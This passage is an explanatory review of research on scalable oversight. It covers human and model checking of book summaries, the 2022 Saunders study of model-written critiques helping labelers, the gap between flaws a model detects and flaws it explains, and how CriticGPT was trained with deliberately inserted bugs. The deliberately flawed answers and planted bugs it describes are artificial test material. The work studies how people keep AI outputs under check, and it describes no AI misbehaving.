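A year later, in *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) did check accuracy, by hiring people who had already read the books for pleasure. For each of 26 new books, an annotator checked five model-written summaries that GPT-4 had split into separate claims, 3,158 across all the books. This took about 11 hours and cost $200 per book, or over two hours and $40 per summary. These figures exclude the reading, which the annotators had done in their own time. Paying them for 12 hours of reading at the same hourly rate would have roughly doubled the cost.

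Annotators judged about 90% of the claims from the best model, Claude 3 Opus, to be faithful to the book, against 70% to 78% for the other four. All five used merging, but Opus worked with pieces of up to 180,000 tokens, so it could process most of the books in one piece. Larger pieces don't guarantee accuracy, though, since GPT-4 with 2,048-token pieces and GPT-4 Turbo with 100,000-token pieces both scored 78%. For half of the false claims, annotators had to infer the error from the story because nothing stated in the book directly contradicted the claim.

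These costs still limit research. When Ou and Lapata tested merging with source passages in 2025, they had people check the summaries of only one book, because hiring several annotators to read more would have been too expensive.

A model could do the checking instead. In 2024, Kim and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus an entire book and one claim at a time, and concluded that it was too unreliable at spotting false claims. *LongNovel* (2026) tested newer models on 600 summaries, half of which contained errors. The summarized texts were between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens long. The paper's main measure averages the share of faulty summaries that a model catches and the share of sound ones that it passes, so guessing scores 50%. At 100,000 tokens, the best single model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, scored 83%, while GPT-5.2 scored 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67%. The last two both did better on the shortest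 texts. A model had inserted many of the errors on request, so the scores may not carry over exactly to errors that summarizers make by themselves. Newer models may also do better, since the test came out before GPT-6 Astra.

*LongNovel* also tried decomposing the check. A program cut each summary into short segments and matched each segment to the most similar stretch of the novel. The model judged each pair separately, and a summary counted as sound only if every segment passed, the same rule Ought had used. On texts of 64,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 81% to 83%, but DeepSeek-v3's fell from 68% to about chance. The researchers attribute the drop to the larger number of decisions, each of which could be wrong. If a sound summary has 20 segments and the model wrongly rejects 2% of sound segments, it will reject about a third of all sound summaries.

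Decomposed checking can work well when each question concerns one part of the book. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) had models write summaries in answer to specific queries, each tied to a passage of about 4,000 tokens, and had GPT-4o check each answer against only that passage. The verdicts agreed with experts' over 90% of the time, at up to 25 times lower cost. A claim about a whole novel can't be checked against a single passage. Kim and colleagues' annotators found claims about themes and style the hardest to document, even when they knew at once whether a claim was true. One said that "an accurate citation would be the whole book" for such claims.

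## Did model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries?

Model-written critiques helped labelers find flaws in summaries of texts short enough to read in full. In the 2022 project, labelers who saw a model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than labelers who worked alone. They also caught 45% of deliberately planted errors, compared with 27% for labelers who worked alone. Both groups spent about the same time on each summary.

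Labelers in the critique experiment could read the whole source, unlike those in the book project, so the experiment measured how much a list of possible flaws helps someone who can already check a summary against its source.

### One model that answers, criticizes and revises

Saunders and colleagues studied topic-based summarization, where the summary covers only one aspect of a text. They used short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages (mostly news), usually under 2,048 tokens long. Labelers wrote and answered over 6,000 questions about more than 2,000 texts. The researchers asked for questions that a keyword search wouldn't answer. Labelers typically also included one question about something the text never mentions, for which the model should leave the answer blank.

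The model learned five main tasks, which the paper illustrates with a story and the instruction to summarize its setting. The story describes a quiet king who never gives orders and does every job himself. It ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve", which reveals that the kingdom is in a video game.

| Task | Output for the Minecraft story |
|---|---|
| Answer the question | The story is set in a medieval kingdom |
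| Say whether the answer has flaws | Yes |
| Write a critique | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Say whether the critique is helpful | Yes |
| Revise the answer | The story is set in a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft |

One model learned all five tasks by behavioral cloning alone. Labelers first wrote answers, and a model trained on those produced new answers for labelers to critique and revise. A model trained on the critiques then wrote 8 to 16 critiques per answer, and labelers marked which were helpful. The final training data for this kind of summary included about 15,000 critiques, 14,000 revisions and 42,000 judgments of critiques.

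Each critique had to name one specific problem. Labelers graded its severity as minor, medium, major or critical, with each level meant to be about twice as bad as the one before. They also sorted many critiques by type, such as coverage (something is missing), accuracy (something is wrong) or coherence (something is confusing).

When the researchers asked the model for a critique, it had to produce one even if the answer was perfect. They therefore needed a way to rank critiques, and took it from the model's own judgment of whether a critique was helpful:

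helpfulness score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

In one published sample, the ranking placed critiques with the right correction above those with a wrong one. An answer about US human rights policy misspelled "principles" as "principals", and all five of the model's distinct critiques concerned that word. The three that gave the right spelling scored between 0.58 and 0.73, and a labeler marked them helpful. The other two, which proposed adding an "l" and adding an "a", scored 0.13 and 0.15, and the labeler rejected both.

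Labelers judged the model's critiques helpful more often than critiques from InstructGPT-style models, which had not been trained on this task. They judged human-written critiques helpful substantially more often than the model's.

### The assistance experiment

For the main experiment, Saunders and colleagues chose longer texts, between 2,048 and 3,840 tokens, so that help could make a bigger difference. Each question came with three answers. The model wrote one, and a labeler wrote the other two, one honestly and one with an intended flaw, meaning a deliberate error or omission designed to be hard to spot.

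Six labelers worked on each question, and none had seen the text before. Two received the model's answer, two received the honest answer, and two received the misleading answer. In each pair, only one labeler saw critiques from the model.

The critiques came from the same model that had written the first answer. It generated eight per answer, with varying amounts of randomness. A program removed duplicates, sorted the rest by helpfulness score and displayed the scores beside them. The labeler could click a button to adopt a critique and then edit the wording.

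The researchers told all labelers to write as many different critiques as possible while reading only as much of the text as that required. They set no time limit, but told labelers to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. Labelers also rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect.

### More flaws, most of them small

Labelers who saw critiques reported more flaws in all three kinds of answer. They found something to criticize in 78% of the model's answers, compared with 54% for labelers working alone. They also gave lower ratings, averaging 4.9 instead of 5.6.

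Most of the additional critiques were minor, and most concerned missing information. Labelers also found more major and critical flaws and more inaccuracies, but these increases were smaller. In a typical minor case, a story's narrator finds a coworker dead beside a golf cart, and the honest human answer places the scene at a "court". The labeler working alone gave that answer a 7 and wrote no critiques. The labeler with help adopted a critique pointing out that the two men work at a golf course, and gave the answer a 5.

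The model's critiques partly replaced the ones labelers would have written themselves. Labelers with help adopted about as many model critiques as the others wrote in total. If the overall count rose by half, they must have written only about half as many of their own. Perhaps the model's list already contained most of what they would have said, or perhaps they looked less hard once they had a list. The experiment can't separate these explanations. For the model's answer about Mike, the labeler working alone noticed that it had the narrator walking to the cart instead of running. The labeler with help reported only that the answer contained unnecessary information.

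Unaided readers miss local errors in newer summaries too. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four widely used collections of summaries that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful to a source. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Five language models scored each sentence, and people's labels followed a summary's average score more closely than they followed the rule. A manual review confirmed that a substantial fraction of the summaries labeled faithful contained errors. People often seem to pass a summary when most of it is right. Asking for a list of specific flaws, as the 2022 project did, works against that habit.

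A list of suggestions can also get labelers into the habit of accepting what the model proposes. Labelers in 2022 edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labeled texts on subjective questions, some with suggestions from a model. The suggestions made them more confident and moved their labels strongly toward the model's. That shift isn't necessarily a mistake on a subjective question. But labelers who accepted every suggestion would also have produced the higher counts of 2022, even if they found no additional real flaws.

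### Checking against flaws known in advance

Saunders and colleagues tested for this with the misleading answers. The labeler who wrote each answer had recorded its intended flaw. That labeler then checked whether the critiques from the experiment covered the flaw, and judged whether each of the other critiques was valid.

| Misleading answers | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
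| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid and novel critiques per answer | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

The error bars are one standard error. A 95% range is about twice as wide, which gives roughly 17% to 37% without critiques and 35% to 55% with them. If the two groups are independent, the difference of 18 points has a standard error of about 7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The increase in valid critiques is about three times its standard error. The evidence in the last row is much weaker, because the difference of 0.06 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.08.

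Labelers found the intended flaw 45% of the time, up from 27%. That is an increase of two thirds, though the paper's introduction gives it as 50%.

In one misleading answer about the government of Azerbaijan, the writer had changed "police service" to "judges", so that the interior ministry appeared to prevent crimes by judges. The labeler working alone made two complaints about missing information but overlooked the change. The other labeler adopted a critique that identified the change.

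The share of critiques that were valid hardly changed when labelers had help, so they were not just accepting everything. But the figures in the table imply that the number of invalid critiques per answer rose from about 0.23 without help to 0.39 with it, or about one more invalid critique for every two additional valid ones.

Even with model-written critiques, labelers missed the intended flaw more than half the time. One misleading answer listed some duties of the Isle of Man Treasury without saying that these were a small part of nearly 50. Two labelers reviewed it, one with critiques and one without, and neither mentioned the omission. The one with critiques instead adopted a critique that had a helpfulness score of 0.04.

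The obvious alternative to a critic is a second labeler. If two people working alone missed flaws independently, at least one of them would find the intended flaw 47% of the time (1 − 0.73²). In practice they would probably miss many of the same flaws and do somewhat worse. By this estimate, the critiques helped about as much as a second labeler would. They didn't require paying someone for a second reading, but training the critic took tens of thousands of labels.

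Saunders and colleagues didn't run that comparison, or compare critiques with any other help except quotations from the text.

The planted flaws also varied in difficulty. In two of ten random samples in the paper, the misleading answer was blank although the text discussed the topic, and labelers working alone caught both. In the Alignment Forum discussion *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team called the test on misleading answers the cleanest in the paper. The colleague expected similar results for natural errors, which are much harder to measure.

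Noticing a flaw didn't always change the rating. Both labelers gave the Azerbaijan answer a 5, including the one who had found the planted error and marked it as major. Another misleading answer said that soldiers had come for a girl's mother, when they had come for her father. The labeler with help reported this as a critical error and still gave the answer a 7. That may have been a slip, but a reward model that learned only from the ratings would have treated the answer as perfect.

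### The time per summary hardly changed

Labelers shown model-written critiques took slightly longer, but the difference disappeared once Saunders and colleagues accounted for how many critiques each labeler wrote. Each additional critique was associated with about one more minute. The whole task took up to around ten minutes, so there was little time to save.

The time per valid critique did fall. Suppose a labeler spends *T* minutes on a misleading answer with or without help:

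- Without critiques: *T* / 0.62 = 1.61 *T* minutes per valid critique
- With critiques: *T* / 0.96 = 1.04 *T* minutes per valid critique

That is a reduction of about 35%. Labelers with help took slightly longer, so the real reduction was probably a little smaller, and a third is a reasonable upper estimate.

For an earlier trial, the paper gives times in minutes. The last column here divides time by critiques.

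| Critiques shown | Minutes per answer | Critiques found | Minutes per critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.08 | 4.8 |

With eight critiques, the time per critique fell by 44%. This trial counted every critique labelers submitted, including trivial and mistaken ones, so the time per valid critique may not have fallen by that much. Four critiques may have saved half a minute per answer, but the difference is about the size of its standard error.

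The researchers also tried highlighting quotations that supported each critique. Highlighting saved a little under a minute and did not change how many flaws labelers found. A much simpler program, which highlighted the longest strings of words that a critique shared with the text, saved almost as much time.

A reduction in time per flaw helps a developer who wants a detailed list of errors, because the same money buys a longer list, but it doesn't produce more ratings per hour for a developer who needs one rating per answer. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) found the same split. Annotators who began with errors already marked by a model took 31 seconds per marked error, compared with 71 for annotators who began with a clean page. Their time per segment of text differed much less, at 52 seconds compared with 58. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, crowdworkers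 were no faster with suggestions.

The 2022 instructions also made it unlikely that help would save much time, because labelers had to keep looking until they had covered nearly everything. In an experiment the researchers later abandoned, help did make labelers faster at choosing between answers. The Alignment Forum post describes the evidence on time as less than satisfying, because the paper only reports that the two groups spent similar amounts of time. Giving both groups the same fixed time would have made the comparison cleaner.

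### An easy task and a familiar critic

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which announced the project, conceded that topic-based summarization isn't hard for people. Labelers working alone already did fairly well, so critiques may help more on tasks people find harder. But the labelers could also check each critique against a few pages of text. If checking took expert knowledge or hours of reading, they might accept more bad critiques, and the experiment didn't measure how many.

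The critic learned from critiques written by the same pool of labelers that it later helped. Saunders and colleagues described this as using the model to make their labelers more careful. That would explain how a model no better than people at the task could help them, since its critiques can remind a tired or hurried labeler of things her colleagues usually notice. Because the model was trained only to imitate, it was also unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, but the largest still failed to explain some flaws that it could detect.

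Later work used critics without that kind of training. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, started with 1,586 summaries that earlier annotators had checked. They prompted a language model to suggest further errors, preferring too many suggestions to too few, and then judged which suggestions were right. The number of known errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had passed as consistent with their sources, 128 turned out to contain errors.

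No group of experts searched the same summaries unaided, so part of that increase may come from more careful readers. The researchers also discarded 181 summaries, over a tenth of the total, because they couldn't tell whether a suggested error was real.

In 2022, labelers comparing critiques agreed with each other about 75% of the time, the same as when they compared answers, so by this measure critiques were no easier to judge. Higher agreement on critiques would have supported the assumption that they are easier to check than answers. Some of the disagreement was surely about which of two sound critiques mattered more. But the task had no objective standard for which critiques were right. The closest substitute was the opinion of the labeler who had written the misleading answer.

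*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) reports an example of the hardest case, a critique that is persuasive but false. Three freelancers checked 96 model-written summaries of very short stories, sentence by sentence, and marked 35 as unfaithful. In 21 of those, labelled "hard", one of the three had missed the error. Three other freelancers then judged the summaries with a list of possible errors from GPT-4, while three of the researchers judged them without help.

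The freelancers with GPT-4's list caught 16 of the 21 hard cases, and the researchers caught 11. But the reported accuracy figures imply that the freelancers with the list also rejected 36 of the 61 summaries that the first freelancers had passed, while the researchers rejected 19. Some of those rejections were correct, because the first freelancers had missed real errors, but others were mistaken. For example, GPT-4 listed three errors in a summary of a story about a woman living under a curse, and none of them was real. The freelancers dismissed two but accepted the third, in which GPT-4 objected to a sentence that correctly called the woman a victim of the curse.

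## Can a model explain every flaw it can detect?

A model cannot always explain the flaws it detects. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues' model picked the better of two summaries more reliably by estimating whether each had flaws than by writing critiques for a labeler to check. This suggests that the model could detect some flaws that it could not put into words.

Flaws that a model can detect but not explain limit critique as an aid because the evaluator sees only the written critique. If the model rates a summary as probably flawed but writes only that the second sentence is unclear, the evaluator learns nothing about the wrong date in the third. Showing her the model's estimate of a 90% chance of a flaw wouldn't help much either, since she still wouldn't know what to check. People have the same difficulty. In an example from the paper, they can easily tell cats from dogs at a glance but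 struggle to explain why a certain photo of a cat doesn't show a dog.

### Larger models criticized their own answers better

A larger model writes better answers, so its remaining flaws are harder to find. Saunders and colleagues compared five models of varying capability. Labelers found nothing to criticize in under 15% of the weakest models' answers, compared with over 30% of the best models'. Even among answers that labelers had found flawed, models had more trouble criticizing those from larger models. If models improved more slowly at criticizing answers than at writing them, each new model's answers would be harder to check with that model's help.

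In this experiment, critics improved faster. When a larger model critiqued its own answers, labelers judged the critiques helpful more often. This held whether or not the count included answers in which labelers had found no flaw.

Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental. Their training data contained more critiques of larger models' answers, although they thought this mattered little. The trend was less clear on simpler tasks with known answers. They trained their models only by imitation, and didn't know whether the trend would hold if they trained both the writer and the critic with reinforcement learning.

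Some later evidence weighs against a general trend. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of errors and self-explanation in six language models, cites a finding by Li (2026) that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. Li's explanation is that stronger models make deeper errors. Correcting an answer differs from explaining its flaw to a person, but both require finding the flaw first.

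### Improving answers with critiques

If a critique contains useful information, the model should be able to use it to write a better answer. Saunders and colleagues compared revisions based on a critique with revisions made without one. Both kinds of revision improved the answers of larger models but did little or nothing for those of smaller models. When the researchers forced small models to revise with a critique, the results were exceptionally bad.

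For large models, revising an answer using a critique seemed to work better than revising it directly, but only if the model wrote several critiques and a program chose the one with the highest helpfulness score. That takes extra computing. Writing eight new answers and keeping the best worked about as well, and making eight direct revisions and keeping the best may have worked better. The critiques therefore contained usable information, but they weren't clearly the most efficient way to improve an answer.

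The apparent benefit can also depend on the judge. In *RAudit* (2026), GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2 assessed the same responses from five models to causal reasoning problems. By GPT-4o's verdicts, critiques corrected more answers than they spoiled for four of the five models. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, three models moved into a different category of behavior.

### Writing, detecting and criticizing on one scale

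To compare the three abilities, Saunders and colleagues measured how good an answer each could deliver:

- **G, the generator:** the model writes one answer.
- **D, the discriminator:** the model writes two answers, estimates how likely each is to have flaws, and keeps the one with the lower estimate.
- **C, the critique:** the model writes two answers and one critique of each. A person checks the critiques, and the answer with the less serious valid criticism is kept.

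In the Minecraft story, suppose the model writes two summaries of the setting, and only one mentions the video game. The model estimates an 80% chance of a flaw in the summary without the game and a 30% chance in the other, so D keeps the one with the game. For C, the model writes that the weaker summary should mention the game, and the labeler confirms this. She dismisses its critique of the better summary, so C makes the same choice. But suppose the model had called the weaker summary wordy without mentioning the missing game, and she had dismissed that critique too. C would then have had no basis for choosing, even though the model's estimates still favored the better summary.

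The researchers then compared the chosen answer with a single answer from the same model. Suppose the single answer is one of the two, picked at random. Half the time it is the chosen answer, which makes a tie and counts as half a win. The other half of the time it is the rejected answer, and the chosen one wins if the choice was right. If the method picks the better answer with probability *p*:

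win rate = ½ × ½ + ½ × *p* = ¼ + *p*/2

Choosing at random gives 50%, and choosing perfectly gives only 75%. With *N* answers, the single answer is the chosen one 1/*N* of the time, so the ceiling is:

(1/*N*) × ½ + (1 − 1/*N*) × 1 = 1 − 1/(2*N*)

That comes to 75% for two answers and about 94% for eight.

As an invented example, suppose D picks the better summary in 80 of 100 pairs and C picks it in 70.

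| | Better answer chosen | Win rate | Lead over G |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | no choice to make | 50% | – |
| C | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| D | 80% | 65% | 15 points |

The difference between D and C, here 5 points, is the discriminator–critique gap. A positive gap means the model's ratings separate good answers from bad ones better than its critiques do, even when a person checks the critiques.

### Detection beat critique on some tasks

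Besides summaries, Saunders and colleagues used synthetic tasks in which a program knew the right answers and took the labeler's place in checking critiques.

| Task | What a critique has to do | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summaries | Point out a real shortcoming | Detection |
| 3-SAT (choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds) | Name a clause that fails | Detection |
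| Adding two six-digit numbers | Name a wrong digit and correct it | Critique |
| RACE (multiple-choice reading questions) | Name a wrongly answered question and correct it | Critique |

Both methods beat a single answer except where the model couldn't do the task at all. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between detection and critique on summaries stayed about the same as models grew. The synthetic tasks showed no consistent trend.

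Critique can outperform the model's own rating because a person or program checks the criticisms. The checker rejects any false criticism of a correct sum, so a correct sum never loses to a wrong one, and the model can guess at an error without penalty. The model's own rating gets no such correction. Saunders and colleagues suspected that without the checker, critique would have done worse than the rating on these tasks too, but they didn't test this. They regarded any help from the checker as a real advantage of having a person involved.

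On summaries, the gap may have causes other than flaws the model failed to explain. The researchers suggested that the discriminator might recognize a particular labeler's style and guess that this labeler's answers tend to have flaws. A rating based on style doesn't identify a specific flaw to report. Labelers also supplied the standard for good summaries, though they had missed many planted flaws in the assistance experiment.

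Two further tests make it less likely that the method alone produces the gap. Giving labelers eight critiques per answer instead of one improved C, but C still seemed to fall short of D. In the second test, the model chose between honest and deliberately misleading summaries, so the right choice was known. Its direct estimate of whether a summary had flaws was more accurate than its helpfulness score for its best critique, however many critiques it wrote. But the helpfulness score may have been higher for trivial complaints than for serious ones, and no person checked the critiques in that test.

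### A critic can find what a detector misses

A model could explain a flaw that it fails to detect. Saunders and colleagues imagined a common security hole that nobody has discovered. Labelers would mark code containing it as safe, and a detector trained on their labels would learn to do the same. A critic might still describe the hole well enough for a person to confirm it.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found something similar while developing CriticGPT. They used pairs of good and bad code to train detectors to identify whether a labeler had inserted a bug. They used a lot of extra data to make the detectors as accurate as possible. The task was hard for small models, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size.

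In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. If the detector had captured every flaw the model could detect, critics should rarely have succeeded there. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a detector isn't enough to extract a model's knowledge, and they left the gap to future work.

The 54% doesn't show that critics are better than detectors overall, because picking the cases where one method does worst usually makes the other look better, and the paper gives no matching figure for bugs that the detector caught and the critics missed. But the figure makes the 2022 gap harder to interpret. If a trained detector misses flaws that the model can describe, it may also miss flaws that the model registers in some other way and can't describe, so the true shortfall could be larger than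 measured.

### Tests of current models

Researchers don't seem to have repeated the 2022 comparison on current models, and common tests of critique aren't designed for it. *RealCritic* (2025) criticizes an established benchmark for counting even a poor critique as good if its verdict on the answer is right. Most benchmarks also used answers collected in advance, so they didn't test how well models criticize their own answers. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) similarly complains that research on scalable oversight mostly measures whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether they identify the real problem.

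*Critique-RL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train critics, then separately measured how accurately they judged answers and how much the answers improved. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the critic's verdicts were right 93% of the time on a set of mathematics problems, but the answers improved by only 2 points. The model writing the answers was already doing well on these problems, so even a good critic had little to fix. On a harder set covering several sciences, the verdicts were right just 51% of the time, yet the answers improved by almost 9 points.

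*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent measurement of the step from detecting a flaw to explaining it. It uses 1,858 pairs of machine learning experiment designs. Each pair contains a design from a published paper and a copy with a single added flaw. Models had to choose the sounder design, and each pair appeared in both orders. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Human reviewers' verdicts on a sample suggest that about 86% of the pairs were valid.

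To find out whether correct choices were lucky, Ebadian and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 read the reasoning behind the correct choice in cases where a model chose correctly in only one order. In 85.5% of the 8,781 cases, the model had named the planted flaw and explained why it mattered. In most of the rest, it had identified the right part of the design but given a different reason. This suggests that current models can usually explain the flaws they detect, at least in this kind of task. The evidence is indirect, because a model did the checking, the reasoning wasn't written to convince a person, and the flaws were in other people's work.

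The same study found many errors of the opposite kind, in which a model described the flaw but still chose the flawed design. One model identified that a design leaked information it shouldn't have, but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. Such a critique could still help an evaluator, who can decide for herself how serious the leak is, as long as minor points don't obscure it.

Models' accuracy was 4 to 19 points lower when they scored each design separately than when they compared designs side by side. Separate scoring is closer to a critic's usual task, since a labeler checking an answer rarely has a flawless version to compare it with.

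*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find errors in chains of reasoning about images. Missing steps were the hardest errors to detect for all six models and for people. Unlike a contradiction, an omission leaves nothing in the text to point to, so the reader has to infer what should have been there.

Few tests compare how well current models criticize their own work and other models' work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 and models from other developers review 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that Opus had probably written, containing 150 planted errors. Opus, reviewing in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4 did about equally well overall but found partly different errors. One review by Opus plus one by another developer's model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus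 found 42.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models.

Song's records of the Opus reviews are also incomplete. Planted errors are a poor test of self-critique, because a model may be worse at seeing its own mistakes. But other evidence suggests that models differ in what they miss. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check work against lists of requirements. On average, their mistakes overlapped by only 16% for research tasks and 21% for coding tasks. One model may therefore be able to explain a flaw that another can't.

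## How were the critic models for code trained?

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, using RLHF, much as it had trained ChatGPT, except that labelers rated critiques of code. The main addition was that labelers first inserted bugs into the code and described them, so when they rated the critiques, they knew of at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

CriticGPT takes a question and ChatGPT's answer as input and outputs a critique made up of passages quoted from the answer, each followed by a comment. McAleese and colleagues took almost all their questions and answers from OpenAI's RLHF data. They kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python, and used only the largest code block in each.

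### Inserting bugs and rating critiques

A labeler introduced a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if she had caught it in a code review. For example, she might take a program that computes a shop's average delivery time, delete the check for days without orders, and write that the program crashes on those days.

To avoid easy bugs, labelers ran an existing critic on the edited code three times and checked that it missed each bug at least once. This filter is loose, because a bug that the critic finds with probability *c* on each independent try passes with probability 1 − *c*³. A bug that the critic finds half the time passes 88% of the time, and one that it finds 90% of the time still passes 27% of the time. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the rule, but checking against a critic still made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both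 critics and the researchers. The researchers updated the critic twice during the project, so labelers checked many bugs against ChatGPT and many others against an early version of CriticGPT.

The same labeler then compared four critiques of the edited code. Models had written three, and the fourth consisted of her own bug descriptions. She scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- Did it point out the inserted bug? (She answered this separately for each bug.)
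- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick, meaning a complaint that is true but trivial?
- Did it contain a hallucinated bug, meaning a problem that the code doesn't have?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, relative to the others?

Labelers tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally preferred a model's critique. They explained their ratings in writing, and more experienced labelers reviewed a sample.

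Data collection took several months. Dividing the token totals in the paper's appendix by the average lengths gives about 7,300 programs with inserted bugs, 5,700 unmodified programs and 45,000 model-written critiques. By this count, a little over half of the programs had inserted bugs, although McAleese and colleagues wrote that the large majority of their training data came from such code.

### Why known bugs help

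When a critique of ordinary code claims that a library function fails on certain inputs, labelers have to judge whether the claim is true, whether it matters, and whether the critique missed something worse. They may disagree on all three questions. If they already know that the code crashes on days without orders, they can at least agree on whether a critique mentions the crash.

Labelers agreed much more on whether a critique named a known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for low-rated ChatGPT code with no bug description. They agreed significantly more on that choice for code with inserted bugs, which came with a description. The description may not be the only reason, because inserted bugs were also more severe on average, which could make the better critique easier to recognize.

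McAleese and colleagues had other reasons for inserting bugs. When labelers don't know of a bug in the code, they may choose the critique whose style they prefer. Many ordinary answers also have no severe problem, so comparing critiques of them teaches a model little about finding one.

Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both inserted bugs and detected bugs (those ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier labeler had caught). GPT-4 scored this comparison in place of human raters. The researchers suspected that the reward model was worse because labelers agreed less about unmodified code. A simpler explanation is that these critics were trained on fewer serious bugs, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

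The inserted bugs also affected what the critic learned to look for. Before the researchers added the search procedure described below, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the project, also acknowledged that the work focused on errors a critic can point out in one place, while some real mistakes are spread across many parts of an answer.

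### From ratings to a critic

McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict labelers' overall rankings of critiques, so a known bug affected it only through the labeler's judgment of the whole critique. The training data included all their critique comparisons and as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as their compute allowed. They then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on the reward model.

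CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pretrained model, but ChatGPT's later training used more data and computing power. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT at a scale closer to CriticGPT's. On detected bugs, even without the search procedure, CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than this version and made fewer false or trivial complaints. The critique data therefore seems to have helped with more than the kinds of bug that labelers inserted.

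Reinforcement learning also led the critic to make fewer comments, though a larger share of them were right. On detected bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than those of the standard ChatGPT. The researchers wanted a way to get longer critiques without filling them with false alarms.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

Their solution, Force Sampling Beam Search, makes the critic keep quoting passages and uses the reward model to choose among the results.

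```
kept = [an empty critique]
pool = []

repeat 4 times:
    new = []
    for each critique in kept:
        force the critic to begin quoting another passage
        sample 4 continuations and add them to new
    add everything in new to pool
    kept = the 2 critiques in new with the highest reward scores

return the critique in pool with the highest value of
    reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages
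```

Before each new round, the program removes the marker that ends a kept critique, along with any closing paragraph that quotes nothing, so the critic must add another comment. The first round extends one empty critique and produces 4 candidates. The other three rounds each extend two critiques and produce 8, so the four rounds produce 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28 candidates in total.

Forcing another comment could easily produce a hallucinated bug when no real ones remain. But the pool keeps the shorter critiques from earlier rounds, so the program can still choose one of those. The length bonus affects only the final choice of critique.

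As an invented example, suppose a program has three real bugs and the pool contains these critiques:

| | Passages quoted | Real bugs missed | Hallucinated bugs | Reward score | Total with bonus 0.3 | Total with bonus 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

With no bonus, the program returns A, which contains no false alarm but misses two bugs. With a bonus of 0.3 it returns B, and with 0.6 it returns C, which finds all three bugs but also reports one that doesn't exist. A developer can change the bonus without retraining the critic.

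McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages, and used the setting that averaged four as the default. They didn't know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing this would have required collecting separate data and training a separate model for each, which they considered too expensive.

The researchers also ran the search with ChatGPT as the critic and the same reward model. This made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they always contained more false and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's most careful critiques. Using the reward model to select among ChatGPT's critiques therefore did not fully replace training the critic.

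### A sound comment and an overstated one

In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code converts the requested path to a full path and checks whether that path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted the check and correctly flagged it as insecure. A file in a different folder called "/safedir_old" would pass, because its path starts with the same characters. So would a link inside the safe folder that points to a file outside it.

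CriticGPT found a real hole and recommended fixing it with Python's `commonpath` function, which compares whole folder names, or with some more robust method. Using `commonpath` alone would fix the problem with similar names but not the one with links, because the function compares the text of the paths without following links.

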